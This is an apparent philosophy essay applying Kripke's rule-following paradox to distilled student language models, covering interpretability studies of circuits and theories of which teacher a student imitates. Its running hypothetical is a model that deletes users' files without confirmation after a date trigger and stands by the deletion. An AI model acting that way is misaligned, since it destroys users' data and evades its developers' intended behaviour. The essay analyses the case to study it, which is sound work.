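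The most discussed recent defense of this view, as applied to people, is Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020), which argues that Kripke's objections succeed only against a crude version of it. Someone who adds on paper is disposed to write 5 under an 8 and a 7, carry the one and go on to the next column. Warren holds that small dispositions like these combine into a general disposition to add, even though nobody has a simple disposition to give the sum of two billion-digit numbers. Lawson makes the related point that a rule needs only a way of carrying on to the next case, not an infinite stock of answers.

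Warren's proposal could matter for a student that learned a procedure. Suppose its teacher adds, and the skeptic suggests that the student is imitating a version of quus that differs from plus only for numbers too long for the context window. If the student adds column by column, its steps favor plus. But a student may get its answers another way, as Qwen3-32B apparently did when it wrote out the steps incorrectly and then gave the right sum.

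Lane objects in *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox* that dispositional theories take for granted what counts as the same sign occurring again. A disposition to answer "68 + 57" with 125 covers many different marks and sounds, and something has to make them all cases of one sign. Lane argues that taking this for granted assumes a solution to the rule-following problem in one place and uses it to solve the problem in another. The objection only partly applies to a student model, because its software converts every text into a list of token numbers, and two inputs are the same if their lists are the same. The difficulty returns when people describe behavior in ordinary words. For example, "Are you sure?" and "Shall I go ahead and delete it?" both count as asking for confirmation, but nothing in the token numbers groups them together.

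### Which inputs count

The training loss already measures how far a student is from its teacher, though only over the sampled texts. The same formula works for any set of texts and any candidate teacher. Let $w(c)$ be the weight that somebody gives to text $c$, with all the weights adding up to one, and let $p_T(v \mid c)$ be the probability that teacher $T$ gives to token $v$ after that text. The distance between the student and $T$ is then the average divergence:

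$$d_w(T) = \sum_{c} w(c) \sum_{v} p_T(v \mid c)\,\log\frac{p_T(v \mid c)}{q_\theta(v \mid c)}$$

On the simplest version of the view, the student is imitating whichever candidate has the smallest $d_w$. The training loss is the special case in which each sampled text has weight $1/N$ and every other text has weight zero. With those weights, $d_w$ is zero for both the actual assistant and the bent one, so telling them apart requires giving some weight to texts outside the record.

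The amount of weight can determine the answer. Suppose there are two candidate teachers, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we count how often the student's reply matches each teacher's instead of computing divergences.

| Inputs | Agreement with A | Agreement with B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 95% | 90% |
| New | 50% | 80% |
| 90% familiar, 10% new | 90.5% | 89% |
| Half familiar, half new | 72.5% | 85% |

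A is closer if nine in ten inputs are familiar, but B is much closer if only half are. The ranking changes when familiar inputs make up six-sevenths of the total, or about 86 percent, although the student itself stays the same.

If the weights come from actual use, the student might be imitating A in an office where people mostly repeat old requests and B in an office where they don't, even though both offices run the same file. Giving every possible text the same weight avoids this, but nearly all possible texts are gibberish, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on how the models respond to gibberish. Counting only sensible requests is more attractive, but somebody has to decide which requests are sensible, and whether a thousand rewordings of one request count once or a thousand times, which is Lane's problem about sameness again.

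The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Suppose that on some request the student gives "ask" a probability of 0.6 and "delete" 0.4, while teacher A gives "ask" 0.99 and teacher B gives it 0.45. The student's most likely reply is the same as A's and different from B's, but the student is ten times closer to B when measured by divergence (about 0.046 for B and 0.46 for A).

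Defenders of the view can accept all of this. Many ordinary comparisons depend on what people care about, and some comparisons between teachers come out the same under every weighting. If the student's probabilities exactly match either the assistant's or the bent teacher's on every text dated 2027 or earlier, no choice of weights can make the other teacher closer. In mixed cases like the one in the table, the student's dispositions settle which teacher is closer only once someone's interests have set the weights. Most real students are mixed cases, because they seldom match any teacher exactly.

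### A student that cannot fail

So far, someone has picked the candidate teachers in advance. If every possible teacher is a candidate, then one of them is an exact copy of the student, which has zero distance from the student on every text and under every weighting. So if a student is imitating the closest possible teacher, it is imitating itself and cannot fail to match its teacher.

Allowing only consistent teachers hardly helps. When the student fits its record perfectly, the copy is a consistent teacher too. When it fits imperfectly, as real students do, the closest consistent teacher is a patchwork that has the recorded probabilities on the sampled texts and the student's own probabilities everywhere else. Measured against this patchwork, the student makes mistakes on the texts it trained on and none on new ones, which is nearly the reverse of what anyone would expect.

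With a shorter list of candidates, the student could make mistakes again. If only models that exist on somebody's server count, the closest one will usually differ from the student in some cases, and those differences can be errors. But the student's dispositions don't determine which models exist, or why existing should matter, so anyone who shortens the list this way is relying on a fact outside the student.

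Lawson's diagnosis of Kripke's puzzle suggests that this problem is more serious for students than for people. She argues that the demand for guidance (a speaker's grasp of the rule has to direct her) is plausible from the inside, as the speaker experiences meaning. The demand for room for error is plausible from the outside, where everyone knows that people sometimes forget to carry when they add. Developers and users always view a student from the outside, and hardly anyone considers its inside view. A standard that the student can never miss looks least like a standard from the outside.

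Warren, like other dispositionalists, replies that only the dispositions a speaker has under suitable conditions determine what she means. Someone who answers 115 when she is tired can still mean plus, because she would answer 125 if she were rested and had time to check. This works for some of a student's failures, such as those caused by a memory fault on the server, which is not a suitable condition. Some replies also differ from what the student is most disposed to do. If it gives "ask" a probability of 0.97, the software will pick something else in about three runs out of a hundred, and we can call those slips because they differ from the student's own most likely reply.

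The deletion in January 2027 is different because the server is working, the student puts nearly all its probability on deleting, and it would stand by the deletion if a user asked it to reconsider. To count this as a slip, the developers would have to list "dated after 2026" among the unsuitable conditions, and their only reason would be that the student stops matching the assistant then. Critics of Warren make the same point about people. Being rested seems a suitable condition for adding because rested people tend to get sums right, so whoever lists the suitable conditions must already know which answers are right.

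### Goals behind a complete record of behavior

People often separate aims from mistakes. When a chess player loses her queen, we say that she wanted to win and blundered, not that she wanted to lose the queen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether complete knowledge of someone's behavior could support this kind of judgment. They were interested in machines that work out what people want by watching them.

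They assume the observer knows the person's policy $\pi$, which is what she does in every possible situation. An explanation of the policy has two parts. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number between –1 and 1, according to how much she wants it, and a planner $p$, which includes all her biases and limitations, turns any reward function into a policy. The explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function fits with some planner, because one possible planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. So even a complete policy doesn't rule out any goals by itself.

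Preferring simple explanations, the obvious remedy, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. They describe three absurd explanations that are, by this measure, about as simple as any explanation can be.

- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces $\pi$ regardless.
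- She plans perfectly, and she wants exactly what she does in every situation. The reward is 1 for that action and 0 for all others.
- She always picks the action she wants least. The reward is –1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else.

Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than $\pi$ itself. No explanation that fits can be much shorter than $\pi$, because running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$. Even the explanation that people would find sensible has a mirror image of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite of everything and her planner works backward. (These results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible explanation the shortest code of all.)

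Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. In support, they point out that human biases are intricate and that judgments of rationality vary a lot between cultures and even within one person. If they are right, a preference for simplicity would favor the absurd explanations. They conclude that people who agree about one another's mistakes must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what counts as roughly rational.

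The student's policy is the full list of its probabilities, and even that list fits both the assistant's rule carried out badly and the bent teacher's rule carried out perfectly. The argument requires only a distinction between a rule and the machinery that applies it, so it holds whether or not the student wants anything. But it covers only behavior, and developers can see much more of a student than that.

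### Looking inside for the slip

Two students could both delete files in January 2027 and behave identically on every other input, yet work differently inside. In the first, a single routine handles deletion requests for every date and decides to ask, but the digits in "2027" disturb a later step and reverse the decision. In the second, an early step reads the year and sends the request to one of two separate routines. The first student seems to be imitating the actual assistant and slipping, while the second seems to be imitating the bent teacher. If so, the inner mechanism distinguishes a student's competence from the slips that hide it, and a student can make mistakes after all.

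Networks can behave alike but compute differently. For example, one network could add by carrying digits and another by looking up stored sums. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to report whether the binary digits they had read so far contained an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. The researchers then tested how many internal units carried the running answer. They copied the activity of a few units from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output followed the copied activity. For the output to do so at least 90 percent of the time, they had to copy two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

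The number of units doesn't specify an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an account of what it takes for a network to use one algorithm rather than another. Its main example is a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

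On their account, a network implements this algorithm if parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's variables and respond to interference in the same way. If an engineer forces the part that stands for "the first pair matches" to take the opposite value, the network's answer should change just as the algorithm's would. In a network that Geiger and colleagues wrote out by hand, two neurons together stand for the first comparison. One measures how far the first object's number exceeds the second's, and the other measures the excess in the opposite direction. Both are zero only when the objects are the same.

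In earlier work with other colleagues, Geiger could not find any groups of neurons in a trained network that lined up with the algorithm's variables. The algorithm appeared only after a rotation, which mixes the neurons' values in fixed proportions to make new quantities. The account therefore allows a translation step before the comparison, and whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm depends heavily on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the danger with a circuit that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step, and also compares the first pair but doesn't use the result. A suitable translation turns this circuit into exactly the two-step algorithm, and every intervention on the algorithm has a counterpart in the circuit. They ask whether anyone would want to say that the circuit really implements the algorithm.

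### How many explanations fit one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit one small network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to try every combination of its parts. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behavior perfectly when everything else is removed. The circuits had on average 535.8 consistent readings each of their neurons as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations. Working in the other direction, they started from just two algorithms for exclusive-or and found 159 ways of mapping them onto the network that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

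When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks they trained had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not reduce the explanations to one either. They acknowledge that their networks are toys, and they allow that having several explanations may be harmless to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. All the explanations of the exclusive-or network give the same outputs. But matching outputs are not enough for anyone who wants to use mechanism to tell a rule from a slip, because the disturbed student and the branching student also give the same outputs.

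A theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the problem. If translations can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm fits any network that gives the same outputs. The proof needs some further conditions, such as that no layer of the network loses information about the input, and Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable. "Decide to ask, then reverse the decision if the year is 2027 or later" and "read the year, then choose between two routines" are different algorithms with the same outputs. Under the theorem's conditions, both algorithms fit both students, so checking which algorithm fits a student can't distinguish a slip from a rule.

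The theorem does not make "always ask" fit a student that deletes files in January, because the outputs differ. It does leave open how a network arrives at its outputs.

Sutter and colleagues also found good matches in experiments where the theorem doesn't apply. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm they tested works out the order in which the names occur and then picks one. With a flexible enough translation, the algorithm perfectly fit untrained Pythia language models, whose weights were still random, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. After full training, the fit was less good for the smaller models, which never learned the task. A random network contains no solution to the task, so the translation, which was itself a trained network, must have supplied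 much of the solution.

One test did expose these matches, because the learned translations failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network should carry over to new inputs. That is surely good advice for researchers, but it is awkward to rely on here, because we wanted to use the mechanism to determine which rule extends the student's finite record, and we can identify the mechanism only by asking how a translation extends beyond the finite record it was learned from.

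### Narrower translations and harder tests

The usual remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, and this restriction has some empirical support. Geiger and colleagues report that much research on language models has found meaningful variables with linear methods, and they know of no large pretrained language model that uses a causal variable requiring nonlinear ones. In the experiment with names, linear translations fit the largest Pythia model well only late in its training, roughly when the model itself began to succeed at the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but admitted that they could not turn the intuition into an argument.

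*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear translations can mislead, because some link causally unrelated features of a network in a way that imitates the variable the researcher was looking for. More flexible translations increase the risk. One let the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the related complaint that a network's activity can be divided in more than one way into the directions that researchers treat as its features.

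It is unclear how far this problem extends in large models. Experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggest that it persists in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) is more encouraging. In pretrained models from three families, alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, as the student in January is.

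Several circuits might also be different descriptions of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but the circuits it examined directly were not interchangeable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which covers six tasks including addition, finds that circuits made of large components are consistent but not specific to their task. If the components that handle deletion requests also handle much else, it may be hard to separate the competence from the disturbance.

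He and colleagues give the best reason for optimism. They show that a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if every mechanism that would make the claim false gives detectably different results. Let $D^*$ be the information per trial that separates the network from the nearest of those mechanisms, and let $\alpha$ be the chance of error that the researchers will accept. On average, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim needs at least

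$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With a 5 percent chance of error and a $D^*$ of 0.01, that comes to about 300. In seven language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, they certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. They also built two four-unit networks with identical outputs but different wiring. No number of trials could tell these apart from their outputs, whereas recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

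Engineers who agree in advance which parts of a network to examine could therefore expect to tell the disturbed student from the branching one. This is consistent with the findings of many circuits in one network, because most of the certified claims concern size, and a claim such as "some set of at most two attention heads carries the answer" can be true of several sets at once. The theorem from Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply here, since it allows translations that redraw the parts at will. Once people agree on how to divide a network into parts, facts about its mechanism look solid, and the argument is then about why that division is the right one.

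An engineer might also compare the student's inner workings with the assistant's without identifying an algorithm in either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes compressing each network's causal structure into a simpler chain of representations and comparing those, although the maps from the network to the simpler model are again not unique. Requiring a close match would be too strict, because a small student might reproduce everything a large assistant does by quite different means, and few people would say that it was therefore imitating something else.

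### An exception inside the algorithm

Even if the engineers establish that the student has one general routine for deletion requests and a disturbance that reverses its decision in 2027, they still have to show that the disturbance is a slip. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that matches the two-step algorithm for pairs of objects almost perfectly. On one pair of different objects, its inner state is the one it normally has for matching objects, and it gives the wrong answer. Another algorithm, with that one exception written into its comparison step, fits the network perfectly. By their definition, the network strictly speaking implements this algorithm and not the simple one, even though it is natural to say that the network misrepresents the two objects as the same.

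The quus problem recurs inside the network. We still have to choose between a simple rule that the student sometimes breaks and a bent rule that it always keeps, because an algorithm can contain an exception as easily as a list of answers can. Geiger and colleagues note that to say a network misrepresents something, we seem to have to prefer some less accurate descriptions of the network to more accurate ones. They mention two possible reasons to do so. The simple algorithm may be more useful for prediction, or the larger system around the network may treat the odd answer as an error and push the network back toward the simple algorithm.

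Some students could supply a little of that push themselves. If a student deleted a file, then restored it from the trash and said it should have asked first, its own behavior would give the developers a reason to call the deletion a slip. The student in January does nothing like that. If the developers retrain it every time it deletes without asking, the push toward asking comes from the developers.

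## The view that training history and purpose decide it

Developers who retrain the student because it deleted a file are judging it against the assistant, usually because the assistant is the model they copied. People judge portraits the same way. If a painter paints Anna so badly that the picture looks more like her cousin, it is still a portrait of Anna because she sat for it, and the nose is wrong because it doesn't match hers. On the historical view, a student likewise imitates the model whose outputs trained it, however it later behaves.

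This gives the student a standard that it can fail to meet. The bent teacher fits the record too, but the assistant produced it. So if the assistant would ask for confirmation in January 2027 and the student deletes the file, the student has made a mistake. The standard also covers inputs that nobody sampled, because the assistant has definite probabilities for them, just as Anna's head has a back that the painter never saw.

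This view has the strange consequence that two identical students can do the same thing and only one of them be making a mistake. A second company that recorded the bent program could end up with a student identical to the first company's. In January both students would delete without asking, but only the first company's would be making a mistake. Defenders can reply that many other facts depend on history, such as which of two physically identical banknotes is counterfeit. They disagree, however, about which part of a student's history matters.

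### Causal origin

One answer borrows from Kripke's earlier work on names. On Koch's account in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, someone first gives a thing a name, and other speakers then learn the name from one another. A person who has overheard the name "Feynman" can use it to refer to Feynman, even if she couldn't tell him from any other physicist, because the chain of speakers leads back to him.

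Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine that Luke has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which claims that he proved arithmetic incomplete, though it was Gödel who did. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, although his one substantive belief fits only Gödel. They cautiously argue that a language model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position.

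What a model's words refer to is a different question from which model it is imitating, but the same reasoning applies. Luke's belief is about Peano even though it fits Gödel. Similarly, the student's behavior in January may be a poor imitation of the assistant even though it fits the bent teacher.

Kripke required more than a causal chain between speakers: each new speaker must also intend to use the name as the previous one did. Somebody who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, and so is not talking about the emperor. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions but argues that their design plays the same role, because developers build them to use words as they are used in the training texts.

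The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training uses those texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as somebody might count the "and"s in a philosophy book without caring what it argues. The essay relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The objection may be a problem for names, but it matters little for distillation, where the developers want to copy the teacher's probabilities.

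### Selected function

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, proposed a direct solution to Kripke's puzzle based on biological purpose. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. Let $\theta$ be how far off center the target's image lies on his retina, in degrees, and $\omega$ how fast it is moving, in degrees per second. To intercept a female he has to turn by

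$$\theta - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180^\circ$$

If the image is 60 degrees off center and moving at 100 degrees per second, the male hoverfly turns by 130 degrees. He uses an inherited mechanism, presumably without calculating anything. The mechanism exists because his ancestors reached females by making turns that fit the formula.

Suppose that no male hoverfly had ever spotted a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. The "quoverfly" rule, which matches the plain rule except that it requires the male to stay put at those speeds, then fits every past success equally well. Millikan replies that the exception did nothing to cause those successes, just as the color of a red, fur-lined coat does nothing to keep its wearer warm. She also supposes that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot for those speeds. All their dispositions would then fit the quoverfly rule, but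 their purpose would still be to follow the plain one, because males caught females only when they followed it. A male who stayed put because of his blind spot would be failing at that purpose.

Training resembles this kind of selection. Asking for confirmation reduced the loss, and the clause "unless it is 2027" contributed nothing, so a student that deletes files without asking in January 2027 has something like a blind spot. Students don't reproduce, but Millikan also allows for purposes that an individual acquires by learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding whatever tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before and even if an infection caused the illness.

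Philosophers disagree about whether training can give a language model purposes that concern the world. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that learning to predict the next token is enough to give a network meaningful inner states, although he thinks its words can have meaning. He points out that a network could learn to continue texts in an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. The purpose of imitating a teacher requires less than a purpose that concerns the world, because the teacher is itself a source of text.

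Millikan admits that her solution assumes the quoverfly rule is the plain rule with something added, not a simple rule in its own right. That assumption requires a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue, which she takes from common sense without defending it. Anyone who rejects the difference can say that "ask" and "ask until 2027" explain the student's success in training equally well.

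### The developer's intention

A third version relies on what people built the student to do. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a thermostat, which has no intentions but whose display can be true or false because somebody designed it to report the temperature. The essay argues that language models get their meaning in the same indirect way, and that if an exact duplicate of a model came together by chance, its output would be neither true nor false. By the same reasoning, a student is imitating the assistant because its developers set out to copy the assistant. Kripke's remark that a calculator malfunctions only relative to its designer's wishes then becomes part of the answer to which teacher the student is imitating.

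The developers need not have thought about January 2027. They can intend the student to do whatever the assistant would do and leave the details to the assistant. This resembles an example from Putnam that Mandelkern and Linzen repeat. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms, partly because they defer to people who can. A skeptic who questions the developers' intention is again raising a doubt about people, not about the student in particular.

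All these versions usually point to the same model. They point to different models if an engineer means to record the assistant but types another model's address. That other model supplied every number in the data, so it is the causal source and the model that training selected the student to match, but the developers intended a copy of the assistant. People would disagree in the same way about whose portrait a painter had made if Anna's twin had come to the sitting and he hadn't noticed.

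### Data from two teachers

Real student models can have more than one teacher. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) cites an advisory in which US agencies report that Alibaba and MiniMax each distilled both Claude models and GPT-5.

Some theories of names allow for mixed sources. Koch describes Gareth Evans's proposal that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it. If the same holds for students, a student trained mostly on Claude data is imitating Claude, though later training on another model's outputs could change that. Michael Devitt's theory allows a name to have several groundings. A student could then be imitating both teachers, though it can't match both where they disagree.

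On the functional version, the target may be a model that nobody has ever run. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of the data comes from teacher A and the rest from teacher B, on the same texts. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are the weighted average of theirs:

$$q_\theta(v \mid c) = \lambda\, p_A(v \mid c) + (1-\lambda)\, p_B(v \mid c)$$

If teachers A and B supply equal shares of the training samples, and A gives "ask" a probability of 0.9 while B gives it 0.3, training pushes the student toward 0.6. That settles the standard for the sampled texts. But if the company used only A for programming and equal shares for email, and no sample contained a legal question, nothing in the training determines the shares for one. The developers' intentions may not help either. They often want the better of the two answers each time, which is a standard of quality rather than imitation.

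Defenders of the historical view can accept that there is no fact about the legal question. If a painter gives one figure Anna's eyes and Ben's mouth, nothing determines whose ears it should have. The student still has a clear standard wherever its two teachers agree.

### A system prompt the student never sees

Suppose the assistant ran under a system prompt $s$ telling it to ask before deleting files, and the company recorded everything except the prompt. The student then learned to give the probabilities $p(v \mid s, c)$ from $c$ alone. If the same model had run with no prompt, it would have deleted many of the files without asking. That would have produced a different record, so the unprompted model is not even a consistent teacher. Training selected the student to match the model and the prompt together.

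The case is harder if the prompt said "Until the end of 2026, ask before deleting a file," because the assistant that produced the data is then a bent teacher. If causal origin decides which teacher the student is imitating, a student that asks for confirmation in January 2027 is making a mistake. On Millikan's account, the date in the prompt played no part in the student's success, so the student's purpose is to ask, and asking is correct. One could instead say the student's purpose is to match that particular assistant, but this is hard to distinguish from the causal version. The developers' intention depends on what they knew. A rival who copies the assistant through a public service never sees the prompt, and may just want whatever the customers were getting.

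Both sides accept the same account of what happened during training but disagree about which part of it sets the standard, so more records could not settle the matter.

### A teacher that was itself a student

Many teachers are distilled from larger models. If imitation worked exactly like naming, a student's target would be the model at the start of the chain, because someone who learns the name "Feynman" from a friend uses it to refer to Feynman, not to the friend. Any quirk the student copied from its immediate teacher would then be an error unless the original model had it too.

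The example of copying a portrait suggests a better answer. Someone who copies a portrait of Anna makes both a copy of that painting and another portrait of Anna. If an ear is misplaced in the original, the new painting cannot match both the original and Anna.

Millikan can say the same about purposes. The hoverfly's formula is a proximal rule about a spot moving across his retina. He follows it as a means to following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it." When he darts after a distant bird, he follows the proximal rule correctly but fails to follow the distal one. Similarly, a student can fail to match the larger model by matching its immediate teacher. Matching the larger model is one of the student's purposes only if success at matching it helps explain why the student is the way it is. Training compared the student only with its immediate teacher, but a company that keeps the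 students closest to its largest model and discards the rest is also selecting for matching the larger model.

If the developer's intention decides which teacher a student imitates, the answer will often be the larger model. A company that wants a cheap version of its flagship may use a mid-sized model only as a convenient source of data. But a rival that copies the mid-sized model may not know that the flagship exists.

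### A student that gives another model's name

Some models name another company's assistant when users ask what they are. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 identified itself as Claude in adversarial tests, and interprets this as a sign that it had absorbed much of Claude's safety training. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT and that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when users asked in Chinese.

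These replies don't prove distillation, because a model can pick up another model's name in other ways. The same list includes GPT-4 identifying itself as GPT-3, most likely because its training data included text about GPT-3, not because OpenAI secretly distilled it from the older model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* also warns that models may hallucinate an identity. A model could learn to say "I am Claude" from any text containing Claude's replies, whether a company collected them systematically or somebody posted them online. A company can also remove Claude's name from its data, so a student that never mentions Claude may still have learned from it.

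Writing style is evidence of a model's source that doesn't depend on what the model calls itself. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* reports that three detectors, which guess the model behind a text, attributed writing by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 almost entirely to Claude. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, has reported that Zhipu ran a distillation campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 shortly before releasing GLM-5.3. The resemblance and the reports support each other. On the historical view, though, resemblance is only a clue to a student's source, which its training history determines.

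If Claude really was the teacher, a student that says "I am Claude" has matched its teacher's reply but said something false. By the causal account of names, its "Claude" still refers to Claude, just as Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano. The developers probably wanted Claude's abilities without its name, so the reply fails by the standard of their intentions. If they trained the student to give its own name instead, they deliberately made it a worse copy. Even an accurate "I learned from Claude" would identify only the source, and would leave open whether the student should do what Claude would do on an input that nobody sampled.

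### The model, its persona or the people behind it

The most serious objection to the historical view is that a source is rarely a single thing. Ostertag makes a similar point about reference in *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. He argues that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between them. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks like water but is made of XYZ. History explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because there was no XYZ around when people here used the word. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because wherever there was water there was also oxygen.

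Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, but chemists themselves use the word "water" in different ways. A chemist who wants warm water for a bath will accept a normal mixture of isotopes, while one running a sensitive experiment may not. Something beyond the word's history has to determine which of their uses count.

A student's history also contains several candidates for the teacher. Every recorded reply depended on the assistant's weights and any system prompt. It also fitted the assistant's persona, a consistent pattern of behavior that can be described briefly, such as "a careful helper". The people whose writing and feedback shaped the assistant are candidates from further back in that history. Grindrod uses Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly, and consumers, who rely on information from others.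 He classes language models as consumers, which would make a distilled student a consumer of another consumer's words.

All these candidates agree in the sampled conversations, but they can disagree elsewhere. On February 29, 2028, for example, an unnoticed bug would make the assistant delete without asking. The student would have to do the same to match the assistant, but it would have to ask first to match the careful helper or the people who trained the assistant to be careful. Training corrected the student only on inputs from 2026 or earlier, so no correction favored one of these targets over another.

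Defenders of this view can add the developers' intentions to the training history. Ostertag argues against the view that history is enough by itself, but he accepts that a richer account that includes intentions might succeed. A team copying the assistant to study its faults wants the student to reproduce the bug, while a company selling the student to customers does not. But developers who never considered whether the student should reproduce the bug may have had no intention either way.

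A defender of the functional version can instead accept several answers. Just as the hoverfly can follow his proximal rule while failing at his distal one, a student can have two purposes, to match the assistant and to be a careful helper. On leap day it will fulfill one and fail at the other. This seems the better reply, although it means that we can't say whether the student has made a mistake without specifying which purpose we mean.

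We don't need either reply to judge the student's deletion of the file in January 2027. If the assistant would have asked then, the careful helper and the people behind it would have asked too, so the student was wrong by all these standards. Training history rules out all but a few of the huge number of teachers consistent with the training data, and those few agree about this file.

The persona is the least secure of that handful. Developers can use records to tell the assistant from the bent teacher, because only the assistant is a particular file on a particular server. A persona is just a pattern, and the recorded conversations fit "careful" and "bent-careful" equally well. To say that the assistant's persona was the careful one, its developers need the distinction between natural and artificial properties that Millikan took from common sense.

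## The view that the simplest or most natural teacher is the one imitated

The assistant's developers can say that its persona was careful rather than bent-careful because "careful" is the simpler and more natural description. If simplicity can settle that, it might also settle which teacher a student is imitating. On this view, the student is imitating the simplest or most natural teacher consistent with its training data. A teacher that always asks before deleting is simpler than one that asks only until the end of 2026, so a student that deletes a file without asking in January 2027 has made a mistake, even if everybody has forgotten where the data came from.

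Kripke rejected simplicity as evidence of which rule someone follows. A bolder proposal is that being the simplest teacher consistent with the training data is what makes a teacher the one the student imitates. Its defenders have to explain what makes one teacher simpler or more natural than another in a way that doesn't depend on the words used to describe them.

### Old words, inborn similarities and natural properties

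Goodman's own answer was that we should project "all emeralds are green" because "green" is better entrenched than "grue", since people have made many predictions with "green" and almost none with "grue". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes him as reaching this conclusion somewhat pessimistically, after trying others. For example, he had considered rejecting "grue" because its definition mentions a time, but a person who starts with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before the time and green after it) has to mention a time to define "green".

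Entrenchment answers Goodman's puzzle about what to predict, but it doesn't answer Kripke's. Although people have often used the word "green" in predictions, Kripke's skeptic asks whether the word meant green or grue all that time.

W. V. Quine tried to show that entrenchment is more than a historical accident. In Buckner's summary of Quine's 1969 work on natural kinds, green things look alike to us because noticing them, unlike noticing grue things, helped our ancestors survive. This addresses Goodman's puzzle by giving people some reason to trust the similarities they notice. For Kripke's purposes, an inborn sense of similarity is another disposition, so his objections about error and normativity apply to it.

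In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis located the difference in the world rather than in people. He argued that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that others are natural to varying degrees. On his view, what someone means or intends has to fit her behavior, but when several candidates fit, the more natural one is more eligible to be what she means or intends, and addition is more natural than quaddition. This is an answer to Kripke. It does less for Goodman's puzzle, because Lewis assumed that reasonable people tend to expect things to be green rather than grue and used this to work out what they believe, without showing that the tendency would lead them to true predictions.

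Lewis's theory could be adapted to the student by judging it against the most natural teacher consistent with its training data. But Lewis weighed naturalness against fit with behavior. A single deletion in January would hardly outweigh a rule's naturalness, but ten years of deletions might, and the theory doesn't include a threshold.

### Why some preference is unavoidable

One could try to avoid appealing to simplicity or naturalness by relying on the data alone. Suppose a record leaves open what a teacher would do on just two inputs, and on each it either asks or deletes. There are four ways to complete the record. The table shows how many of the two inputs each of two guesses gets right under each completion.

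| What the teacher would do | Guess: ask, ask | Guess: ask, delete |
|---|---|---|
| ask, ask | 2 | 1 |
| ask, delete | 1 | 2 |
| delete, ask | 1 | 0 |
| delete, delete | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

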